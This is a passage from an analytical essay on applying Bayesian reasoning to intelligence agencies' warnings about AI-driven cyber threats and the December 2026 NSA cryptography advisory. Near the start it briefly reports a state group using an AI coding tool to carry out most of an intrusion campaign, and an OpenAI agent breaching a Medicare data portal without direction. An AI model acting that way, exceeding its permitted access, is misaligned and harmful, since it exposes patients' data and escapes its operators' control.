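Two of the NCSC's forecasts were reassuring because they gave dangerous developments a low probability. The first, that more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025, has held up as far as anyone outside the agencies can tell. Later evidence has come closer to contradicting the second. In May 2025 the analysts judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely "to 2027" and said that skilled people would need to stay involved. Six months later Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. People still made a handful of the important decisions in each operation, so the attacks did not contradict the forecast.

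In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age. The agent misbehaved without an attacker directing it, so the breach doesn't settle the forecast either, although it makes an automated attack easier to imagine. The forecast period ends in less than four weeks if "to 2027" means until the year begins, or a year later if it includes 2027. Even if the "unlikely" event happens, that would not prove the analysts wrong, since they gave it a chance of about 30%.

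The most prominent recent reassurance followed a series of technology failures between 11 and 17 November 2026. The failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that a cyber attack had caused the failures or that they were linked.

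A statement early in an investigation that there is "no evidence" of an attack is weaker evidence against one than it sounds. If officials would say it 95% of the time when there had been no attack, and 60% of the time when there had been one that they had not yet found or did not want to discuss, it should lower a 10% suspicion of an attack only to about 7%. The companies' agreement adds some evidence, because Microsoft, JPMorgan and Apple each keep their own records, and all of them would have had to miss or hide the signs. But each also had a reason to prefer an accident to a break-in as the explanation.

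Three weeks later, nothing public has contradicted the reassurance, but it is too early to judge its accuracy. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the agency's own repairs, part of a general rush to fix flaws that AI had found. This part of the reassurance deserves more trust than the rest because it was embarrassing to admit about an agency that had told everyone else in June to speed up their repairs.

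## The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA issued a warning that, unlike the June statement, identified the source of its secret information. AI companies had told the US government about weaknesses in encryption that people were still using. Two of those companies confirmed this three days later. Nobody who has seen the findings has said officially which algorithms are weak, or how weak, so outsiders had to work from the wording of the guidance and what the senders did.

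### Before the warning

Much of what the NSA asked for in December was not new. At the end of September it had announced measures to protect classified systems against quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for those systems have to use post-quantum algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order had already moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. The agency might well have repeated its appeal in December with nothing new to report, so the appeal alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the new information was in one sentence about AI companies.

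In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, that progress on the mathematics behind encryption was much faster than expected. The private talks had begun in the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause the work.

In separate research published on 30 November, Anthropic reported that one of its unreleased models had found a theoretical quantum attack on lattice problems, which the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic said that the method broke nothing in practice but left the company "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to encryption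 in use.

The NSA's warning was about existing encryption algorithms, while the lattice research was about the ones that will replace them. Anyone who confused the two would have concluded that both old and new encryption were failing, with nothing safe to switch to. The mistake was easy to make on 2 December because the NSA did not say which discoveries it meant. Otto's article that day presented the NSA's push as a response to the lattice research.

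### The statements of 2 to 5 December

The NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which hold classified information, to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reprints the main paragraphs of the warning. The agency cited "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", which "frontier SI companies" had disclosed. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for advanced AI.) It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat".

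The same day, the NSA published a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, saying that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA signed both texts, the first for people who guard state secrets and the second for everyone else. A threat can be serious for one group and remote for the other, so the texts do not necessarily show that American agencies could not agree, as Kobie (2026) concluded in *Confused by warnings?*

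Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations that night to switch as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, was blunter, writing "Do not ignore this." He said that his company had been briefed and that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He later softened this, advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*).

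On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse said that it was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work. He would not name the algorithms or say whether quantum computers were involved. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

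On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement saying their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they affect neither the post-quantum standards nor the lattice results. The companies said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

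All the senders offered some reassurance, in slightly different words.

| Sender | Reassurance | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Three US bodies, 2 December | No "immediate and widespread threat" | An immediate threat to a few targets |
| NCSC, 3 December | "There is no immediate threat" | A threat later, from states |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | A threat to governments |

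The American wording is the weakest, since it would be true even of an attack that a rich state could mount tomorrow against a few victims. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the companies' version as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption was imminent. That seems right for bank customers, but the companies' version gives less assurance about the security of an embassy's cables.

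### Reading the list of algorithms

Within hours of the warning, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, published a guess at what the NSA was hiding. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These curves, chiefly P-256 and Curve25519, protect much of the internet's traffic.

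He started from the methods that the NSA told operators to look for in their systems. The agency named elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, a category that includes P-256. It also named a family of signatures that usually runs on Curve25519, and pairing-based cryptography, most of which uses groups of about 256 bits. It did not name RSA, and it recommended RSA with 3,072-bit keys or P-384 as a stopgap for systems that can't yet use post-quantum signatures.

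Valsorda also thought the discovery worked on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would be no threat without a large quantum computer, and the NSA reported no progress on building one. The agency also accepted a widely available combination of Curve25519 and ML-KEM, although it had previously resisted such pairings, and he took this as a sign of haste.

The list of examples is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it is eleven years old. The NSA told operators to check for anything outside its approved lists, and P-256 had been off them since 2015. An agency in a hurry for any reason might have included the same examples. The stopgaps are more informative, because the NSA is unlikely to have directed owners of classified systems to RSA if AI had found a serious weakness in it.

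Suppose a forecaster, before reading the guidance, gave a 40% chance that the weakness affected 256-bit curves but not RSA, 40% that it affected RSA, with or without the curves, and 20% that it affected something less common. Suppose also that the NSA would have written guidance like this 90% of the time in the first case, 10% in the second and 50% in the third. The forecaster should then raise the first probability to 72%, lower the second to 8% and leave the third at 20%. Nearly all of the increase in the first comes from what the NSA was still willing to recommend.

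Shostack recommends an account of the advisory by Steve Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, for its history and context. Bruce Schneier added to his own post of 3 December that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, and warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, wrote that people were reading too much into the advisories. He saw them as setting a strategic priority, not announcing an emergency. Joyce was writing about urgency and Valsorda about which algorithm is weak, so both could be right.

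Bitcoin's price fell too. Owners prove their coins are theirs with signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so traders who believed Valsorda had a reason to sell. But they were reading the same public texts as everyone else. A price also depends on both the chance of a disaster and its size, so a 10% fall would fit either a 10% chance that bitcoin becomes worthless or the near certainty of an expensive upgrade. Some people probably sold because they expected others to.

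| Inference on 2 December | Evidence by 7 December |
|---|---|
| The new standards are unaffected | Confirmed by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| RSA is fine for now | The Financial Times reported the same. Prince had said to assume otherwise |
| 256-bit curves are affected | Schneier's unnamed source, and Google's decision to drop P-256 certificates from its Chrome browser. No official confirmation |
| The attack needs no quantum computer | Still open. Whitehouse declined to say |

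Chrome's decision is the best new evidence for the third inference, because Google was one of the companies that had reported progress to the NSA, and its engineers may know more than they can publish. They may also simply be following the NSA. Schneier's source may be one of the few people with a briefing, so the two clues may not be independent. A joint likelihood ratio of 2 seems generous enough, and raises the forecaster's probability from 72% to 84%.

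On 3 December, NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring older standards. It would inadvertently settle the matter if it required P-256 to be retired years before 3,072-bit RSA.

### Who may speak, and who may do the research

NIST sets civilian cryptography standards, but its statement names no algorithm. Soghoian points out that the statement's one expression of confidence appears to concern the published lattice work, and that NIST does not seem to address the private disclosures. The most useful technical information has come from the NSA, which much of the field regards as hostile.

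As Soghoian understands it, the cryptographers who know the details have sworn secrecy and would lose access to the biggest event of their careers if they talked. They must keep quiet whether the news is good or bad, so a forecaster can infer nothing from their silence. Experts who haven't been briefed can only guess. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST as its public voice. An academic who had checked the mathematics would also be a better source than another Five Eyes agency, whose errors are likely to match the NSA's.

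Reuters reported on 6 December that, according to two anonymous sources, the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The sources said the agency also wanted a first look at significant findings and limits on what customers could do with commercial models. They said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be binding or who would enforce them. VandeHei, reporting the same day, was unsure whether every company had paused.

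Clearances would be awkward for companies that employ cryptographers from many countries. One source said that some foreign researchers could be barred from reading their own work if it were classified. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," since foreign companies would carry on. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts made a similar argument, that controls would harm national security.

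OpenAI has been on both sides. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. A day earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the statement, which cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. VandeHei called the arrangement smart and proactive, but also described it as something like a secret regulatory regime.

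Under the limits, outsiders would learn less from an absence of bad news. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that AI companies will find a serious flaw in some other algorithm next year. If the companies would publish such a finding 70% of the time, a year of silence should lower the estimate to 7%. If NSA rules cut the chance of publication to 10%, the same silence should lower it only to 18%. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many people have tried and failed to break it, and that trust depends on hearing about any attempts that succeed.

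### Did the NSA already know?

Some people suspect that the models rediscovered an NSA secret. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, starts from the agency's 2015 advice, which dropped P-256 but kept P-384 without explanation. Wang says Alfred Menezes, who studied that advice with Neal Koblitz, suspects the same.

Wang's best argument is that the NSA recommends P-384 as a stopgap, which suggests it has studied the attack for years and knows its limits. New attacks usually improve, so an agency that had first heard of this one a few months ago should worry that it would soon reach P-384. Wang also thinks the NSA resisted pairing elliptic curves with post-quantum methods because it knew the curves added little.

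Valsorda draws the opposite conclusion from the NSA's sudden acceptance of such a pairing. He thinks this makes it more believable that the agency resisted earlier only because it wanted simplicity. There is an ordinary explanation for P-384 as well, since it was already on the approved list and systems that can't run the new algorithms need something to run. Whitehouse did call the discovery new, though he may have meant new to him.

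The earlier estimate was that dropping P-256 should raise the chance of a secret NSA advance from 5% to about 10%. If 256-bit curves really are the weak point, that estimate should rise again. The weakness had to exist if the NSA had such an advance. Suppose that, without one, there was a 20% chance that the weakness existed and that AI would find it by 2026. The estimate then rises from 10% to 36%. For someone who had thought the curves safer and put that chance at 10%, it rises to 53%, because a more surprising discovery is stronger evidence that somebody already knew. Whitehouse's use of "new" is evidence against this. If he would have used the word 60% of the time when the NSA had known and 95% when it had not, the two figures fall to 26% and 41%.

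That is a lot for a theory that no document or witness supports. Both figures also depend on an assumption about the curves that no official has confirmed. If the theory is true, the NSA let most of the internet rely on a weak algorithm for eleven years, and may have warned people only because AI had ended its monopoly.

### Three separate forecasts

The warning bears on at least three questions, and the evidence for each comes from different people. That week's arguments were about whether it was simply "true". A well-read outsider could reasonably assign the probabilities below.

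| Question | 1 December | 7 December | Mainly on whose word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has AI found a real, unpublished weakness in widely used encryption? | 20% | 99% | The NSA, then Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Could a rich government use it to work out one real key within a year? | 3% | 35% | The companies' actions, against the NCSC's |
| Will there be public evidence by the end of 2027 that someone outside the US has a working attack? | 1% | 10% | Nobody's. It is an estimate from the other two |

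The first question is close to settled. The NSA might have had a 50% chance of announcing such discoveries if companies had made them, and perhaps a 0.5% chance if they had not, since the companies could have contradicted it the same day. That ratio of 100 raises a prior probability of 20% to 96%, and the companies' own statement brings it close to certainty. The NCSC's confirmation added less, because its information came from the United States. It still added something, because the recipient of a mathematical argument can check it, unlike an intercepted message, and the NCSC's parent, GCHQ, employs people who could do so. Whitehouse did not say whether they had checked it.

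Severity is much harder to judge. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken once any attack beats the best one known when people adopted the algorithm, even if nobody could carry the attack out. A billion computers, each taking a billion steps a second, would need about 11 trillion years for the 2^128 steps of the best public attack on P-256. They would need 40,000 years for an attack of 2^100 steps, about 15 months for one of 2^85, and two weeks for one of 2^80. Schneier's source could have meant any of the last three attacks by "broken."

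A forecaster who gave a 20% chance to a real weakness and a 3% chance to a severe one would raise the 3% to 15% once the weakness was certain, even without further evidence, because 3 is 15% of 20. The NSA's phrase "significant threat" and Prince's alarm, weighed against the official reassurances, might double that to 30%.

The senders' later actions are better evidence than their adjectives. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the switch of their own systems forward "from several years out to the first half of 2027", with critical systems earlier. This takes engineers' time, most of which would be wasted if the finding had little practical importance, and the two companies know more about the finding than anyone outside government. But they had just told everyone else to hurry, so they would have looked foolish if they had not hurried too. If they would set such a date 80% of the time for a severe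 weakness and 25% of the time for a mild one, the forecast that the weakness is severe rises from 30% to 58%.

The NCSC kept its timetable, which asks organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. It called for "urgent action" in line with those dates, and its chief executive recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Whitehouse said only that the deadlines "aren't optional". An agency that expected states to be reading British secrets in 2027 would have a strong reason to bring the date forward. But it might not do so within a day, and hospitals and water companies cannot change systems as fast as an AI company can. If the NCSC had a 50% chance of keeping the date given a severe weakness and a 90% chance given a mild one, the forecast drops back to 43%.

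VandeHei's account lowers it a little further, to about 35%. His sources said the companies had not cracked encryption but plausibly could if they "threw enough compute at it". He doesn't explain whether that means computing power to run a known attack, which would be alarming now, or to have AI search for a better one, which would make the weakness a promising lead.

The NSA's request for a pause hardly changes the estimate. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and an agency would not ask for such a delay over something trivial. But the NSA breaks codes as well as making them, so it would want the first look at any new method, even one that is harmless today.

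The third forecast follows from the other two. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, although they have not said that they found the same one, and a foreign laboratory with similar models could probably do the same. I put the chance of that at 70% by the end of 2027. A state that succeeded would try to hide it, so I put the chance of the public finding out at 40%. Multiplying 35%, 70% and 40% gives about 10%. Most of the experts described in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) would probably be comfortable with that estimate. They saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption and still advised businesses to move quickly.

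An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a method exists, so records that must stay secret until 2040 are at risk from any attack developed before then, whether or not it comes in 2027. The NSA gave this reason for haste even when the only worry was quantum computers. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Signatures, which prove that a website or a software update is genuine, are further behind, and Valsorda expects them to take longer to migrate. Forging a signature later does not reveal old messages, so the deadline for replacing signatures is the first working attack.

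## A procedure for weighing a warning

The arguments over the December warning were hard to settle, partly because people were answering different questions and seldom attached a probability to their answers. A forecaster can avoid both problems by taking every public warning through the same steps:

1. Turn the warning into a question with a deadline and a test.
2. Set a prior from public evidence.
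3. List the reasons the agency might have had for speaking, whether the claim is true or false.
4. Estimate how likely each reason was to produce the warning if the claim is true, and if it is false.
5. Discount for sources that share evidence and for known bias.
6. Look at what the agency itself does about the danger.
7. Update the prior with Bayes' rule.
8. Write the forecast down, and score it after the deadline.

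The June 2026 statement is a demanding example, because the Five Eyes signatories left the forecaster to supply both the probability and the deadline.

### A question that someone could settle

Researchers turned secret reports into testable questions for the classified US prediction market. In an invented example of their method, a report warns that a country is at greater risk of widespread violence. The matching question, which anyone who followed the news could settle, is whether two particular groups will clash before 1 January 2014 and kill at least 100 people within a week, with at least ten dead on each side.

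The claim about unskilled criminals needs similar treatment. The question could be whether criminals without specialist skills will have used a public AI model to find and exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker by the end of June 2027. The answer is yes if Google, Microsoft, an AI company or one of the six signing agencies publishes a report of such an attack by the end of 2027, which allows six months for slow investigations. A model is public if anyone can download it or buy access without a background check. The attackers are unskilled if the investigators judge that they could not have found the flaw without the model.

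Some attacks never become public. If the forecaster thinks an attack of this kind has an 80% chance of appearing in a published report in time, they record 80% of the probability that the attack happens.

CyberScoop read the statement as saying that advanced hacking abilities will become broadly available. That claim could be tested separately, by whether AISI finds by June 2027 that a public model does as well on its cyber tasks as Claude Mythos Preview. A public model could easily do so without any unskilled criminal exploiting an unknown flaw.

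### The prior

Suppose the forecaster searches public reports in June 2026 and finds no attack of this kind in the three years since OpenAI released GPT-4. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events with few or no precedents, adds one imaginary year with an attack and one without. That gives one year with an attack out of five, or 20%.

The 20% may be too low, because the rule ignores trends and AISI had measured a steep one. But the question also requires several things to happen together, so a careful person could defend 10%. Applying the likelihood ratio of 3 used earlier to Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos raises 20% to 43%, which is the prior for the June statement.

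### Why the agencies might have spoken

The forecaster now lists the possible reasons for the statement and estimates how likely each was to be the main one. These figures are illustrative.

| Main reason for the statement | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or secret reports pointed to the danger | 25% | 10% |
| Ministers and company boards wanted an answer about Mythos | 25% | 25% |
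| Agencies wanted companies to install updates faster, as they always do | 20% | 20% |
| US officials wanted support for their limits on Anthropic's models | 5% | 5% |
| Any reason | 75% | 60% |

The agencies may have findings that point to the danger even if the claim is false, because a test can mislead or show what a skilled attacker, rather than a novice, would do with a model. The other three reasons apply equally in both columns. Berger noted that the US export controls came only a week before the statement, but that timing would have been the same whatever criminals do in 2027.

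Dividing 75% by 60% gives the ratio of 1.25 used earlier, which raises the forecast from 43% to 48%. If findings were the only possible reason for a warning, the ratio would be 2.5 and the forecast would rise to 65%. The table therefore already accounts for the known pressures on the agencies, and a forecaster who discounted the result again for bias would count them twice.

The table already covers the joint statement, so the number of signatures needs no further adjustment. Someone who had estimated a likelihood ratio of 1.25 for a single agency would still have to account for the other five. If the agencies' errors correlate at 0.8, the forecast becomes 49%. Treating the six as independent would raise it to 74%.

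On 22 June the agencies announced no spending or deadlines of their own, so their conduct gave no evidence about the warning. In November the NSA's own repairs reportedly caused an outage, which suggests that it was following the June advice even though this disrupted its own work. But the NSA has far more to fear from foreign intelligence services than from unskilled criminals, so for this question its haste should get a likelihood ratio barely above 1.

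### How far the answer depends on the inputs

| Ratio for the June statement | What the forecaster would have to believe | Probability of an attack | Probability of a published report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agencies would have said the same whether or not the claim was true | 43% | 34% |
| 1.25 | The table of reasons is about right | 48% | 39% |
| 2 | Outside pressure would seldom have produced a statement | 60% | 48% |
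| 3 | The statement was as informative as a first warning from the cautious agency | 69% | 55% |
| 5 | The agencies had reliable findings and little other reason to speak | 79% | 63% |

A ratio above 3 would be hard to defend. The nearest measured figure is 2.75, based on what readers who could see the analysis inferred from 41 secret reports.

The prior matters at least as much. With a ratio of 1.25 for the June statement, a forecaster who began at 10% before the April announcement ends at 29%, and one who began at 30% ends at 62%. That gap is wider than the gap between ignoring the June statement and giving it a ratio of 3.

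| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks of this kind by June 2026 | None in three years (assumed) | Data, once someone has done the search |
| Probability before April | 20% | A formula applied to that count, accepted by judgement |
| Ratio for Anthropic's announcement | 3 | Judgement |
| Ratio for the June statement | 1.25 | Judgement. Reporters have documented the pressures but nobody has measured their strength |
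| Correlation between the agencies' errors | 0.8 | Data on other kinds of experts, applied by judgement |
| Chance that an attack reaches a published report | 80% | Judgement |

Most of the inputs are judgements, so the 48% is much less precise than it looks. Writing them down lets a critic change one and see how the result changes. Two people who disagree about the June statement may find that they agree about the agencies and disagree only about what was likely in April.

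### Keeping score

The forecaster should record the question, the test, the date, the reasons and two probabilities, 34% before the statement and 39% after it. If a qualifying report appears, the Brier scores will be 0.44 and 0.37, so the warning will have improved the forecast. If none appears, they will be 0.12 and 0.15, so the warning will have made the forecast slightly worse. A single result proves almost nothing, but if the second probabilities score worse on average than the first over several dozen warnings, the forecaster is giving agencies too much weight, or giving it to the wrong ones.

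New evidence needs a new dated entry. In September, Google found that attackers mostly exploit known flaws, which lowered the probability of an attack to about 42% and returned the recorded figure to 34%.

Agencies may judge the same warning by another standard. Riehle (2025) explains in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* that intelligence services have asked whether analysis met their professional standards, proved accurate, or made a difference to a decision-maker. He finds fault with all three methods. If companies installed updates faster after June, the signatories could reasonably call the statement a success even if its forecast fails, but a forecaster should score only the forecast's accuracy.

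### Grades, grids and markets

Intelligence services already do part of this work with the Admiralty Code, which grades the source with a letter and the information with a number, from A1, the best, to E5. Under an older NATO standard, a 1 meant that other sources had confirmed the information. An analyst might therefore give the June statement a 1 because it matched Anthropic's announcement, even if the agencies had relied on that announcement. The number also reflects how well a report fits what people already believe, so someone who combines it with a prior counts the prior twice. Neither grade shows how often the source raises false alarms, which the likelihood ratio depends on.

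In practice analysts rarely use the full scale. They tend to give matching grades, such as A1 or C3, and reportedly give most sources a B2. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe a 1975 test in which US Army captains first chose between pairs of graded reports and then gave each grade a probability. In about a third of cases, the probabilities did not support the choices. In new experiments with 74 analysts and 175 members of the public, Kelly and colleagues found that people rating how trustworthy information was gave more weight to its source's grade than to its own. They also reanalysed the earlier finding that analysts judge a report less consistently when its two grades conflict. That inconsistency probably came from the formula for measuring error, so there is less reason to worry that analysts will judge surprising claims from good sources inconsistently.

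Dick Heuer, the former CIA officer who questioned the secrecy experiments, devised a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling too early on a favourite explanation. The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst adds up only the poor fits and favours the explanation with the lowest total. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support the idea that the agencies had a real finding and one strongly contradicts it. Suppose the same five pieces have almost no bearing on the idea that the agencies were under pressure, except that one mildly contradicts it. The method would favour pressure, because it ignores the four pieces that support a real finding.

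The grid doesn't include prior probabilities either. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that its results depart from Bayes' theorem when some explanations start out much likelier than others. In their experiment, 50 British analysts judged which of four tribes a detained person belonged to, using 12 clues and the tribes' shares of the population, which ranged from 5% to 45%. Half the analysts used Heuer's method. They were much better at recognising which clues were informative, but their final probabilities were no more accurate than the other analysts', and they made less use of the population shares.

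The probabilities each analyst gave for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% among those using the method and 154% among the rest. Scaling each analyst's figures back to 100% cut the average error by about a third. The same mistake could also spoil a table of reasons. In the table for the June statement, each column has to add up to 100% including the probability that the agencies said nothing, which is 25% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false.

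Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates a more realistic task. Participants judged whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist, using background checks worded as "likely" or "highly likely" and reports from informants with Admiralty grades. Those who used Heuer's method did no better than those who did not, and both groups changed their minds too little, even judged by the probabilities they had attached to the evidence themselves. Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment in which users of the method treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the overlap was made obvious. Users could easily make the same mistake with a warning signed by six agencies, counting each signature as a separate piece of evidence. The method's list of rival explanations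 is still worth keeping, and is the third step of the procedure.

Prediction markets can supply a prior and show how other people weighed a warning. If a market price moved from 30% to 36% just after a warning, with no other news that day, the traders treated the warning as having a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. A forecaster who adopts the new price and also applies a ratio would count the warning twice. But traders may be reacting to a newspaper's version of the statement, few people may be trading, and there may be no market on the exact question. Public markets on security questions have also met political resistance. The Pentagon cancelled one in 2003, a day after announcing it.

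### When to act

Ministers and company boards have to decide what to do, and an event can be worth preparing for long before it becomes likely. The cost-loss rule, which meteorologists apply to decisions such as whether to salt a road, is to act when:

probability of the loss > cost of protection / loss that the protection would prevent

Suppose a company can spend $50,000 on protection that would prevent a loss of $1 million. The protection is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above a threshold of 5%. At a probability of 3%, the expected loss without protection is $30,000, so the company shouldn't buy it. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability to 8.5% and the expected loss to $85,000, so the company should now buy the protection.

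The company will probably have wasted the money, since there is still a 91.5% chance that no attack happens. But if it faced 100 such warnings, it would spend $5 million and prevent about $8.5 million of losses. A board that asked only whether an attack was likely would ignore all of them.

The rule also makes some arguments about the exact ratio unnecessary. Here any ratio above 1.7 is enough to cross the threshold, so a board that thinks the right figure is between 2 and 5 doesn't need to narrow it further. With a ratio of 1.25, the probability rises only to 3.7%, and the board should not spend the money.

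The probability used has to be the company's own chance of loss. If unskilled criminals begin exploiting unknown flaws, a given company might have a 10% chance of being seriously harmed. A board that knew of Anthropic's announcement would then have put the company's risk at 4.3% before the June statement and 4.8% after it, so the statement should have changed its decision only if its threshold lay between the two. A board that had heard nothing in April would have gone from 2% to about 4.8%, a range that contains many more possible thresholds, so the statement was far more useful to such boards.

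Most of the measures the signatories recommended also stop ordinary intruders. If faster updates cost $50,000 but would prevent $40,000 in losses from routine break-ins, the net cost is $10,000 and the threshold falls to 1%. A company in this position should have sped up its updates even before the warning about frontier AI.

The rule treats a loss of $1 million as 20 times as bad as a loss of $50,000, so a firm that the larger loss would bankrupt should act at a lower probability than the rule sets. The rule also ignores the option of waiting. A minister who can delay for three months with little harm may learn enough to avoid a large mistake. Ministers, unlike company boards, can also ask to see the evidence first.

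### How agencies could earn more weight

The easiest way for agencies to make their warnings more informative without revealing their sources would be to print a probability range beside each main claim. Officials who fear that "30%" would sound like permission to relax could explain in the next sentence why protection is worthwhile even if the probability is only 5%. If six agencies have different estimates, they could publish the lowest and the highest, which would be more informative than a phrase that all six can accept.

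Deadlines are harder for an agency to give. If only three people knew that an attack was planned for a particular Friday, naming the day could expose the one who talked. Attackers can also postpone, which makes a true warning look false. Giving a window of a year or more avoids most of both problems, and it suits claims about AI capabilities, which attackers can't postpone.

Agencies could also brief outside experts with security clearances and let them publish a verdict. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament already reads secret material and publishes reports with the sensitive passages removed. Suppose a panel of independent cryptographers or AI researchers would endorse 80% of sound warnings and 30% of unsound ones. If the panel's errors were unrelated to the agencies', its endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 2.7 and would raise the June forecast from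 48% to 71%.

Having a security-cleared panel review the evidence works only if the agency promises in advance to publish the verdict either way. If it published only favourable verdicts, the public could not tell whether a panel had reached an unfavourable one or had never met. Clearances can take months, and nationality rules exclude many of the best researchers. An agency that chooses its own panel may choose people who want to be invited back.

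Later declassification would help readers judge future warnings and might make officials more careful now. In the earlier example, an agency whose errors had only a 10% chance of discovery gained by warning regardless of what it believed. A rule that opened the files after five years might raise that chance to 50%. With the same gains and losses, the agency would then benefit on average only from warnings it thought more than 60% likely to be true. But five years is too short to protect some informants, partners can refuse consent, and reviewers cost money. Officials who can choose which files to open will be tempted to pick the successes, so the rule would have to cover every warning and require officials to mark whatever they withhold.

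An agency could use a hash function to keep a forecast secret until its deadline and then prove what the forecast was. It would write down the full forecast, including the probability and the deadline, add a long random string, and publish the hash of the result alongside the vaguer public warning. After the deadline, it would release the text and the random string so that anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had changed a word. Without the random string, an outsider could discover the forecast early by hashing "1% likely", "2% likely" and so on until one matched.

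An agency could still cheat by sealing one forecast that the attack will happen and another that it won't, then opening only the correct one. To prevent this, it would have to number its sealed forecasts, fix a date for opening each, and accept that outsiders will count any unopened forecast as wrong. Lawyers might object to publishing even the digest of a classified document, so the sealed text should contain the forecast but not the evidence. Readers would also have to trust the hash function, since someone who could find collisions could prepare two forecasts with the same digest. An agency with the NSA's history would do better to use SHA-3, which academic and industry cryptographers designed and NIST chose in an open competition.
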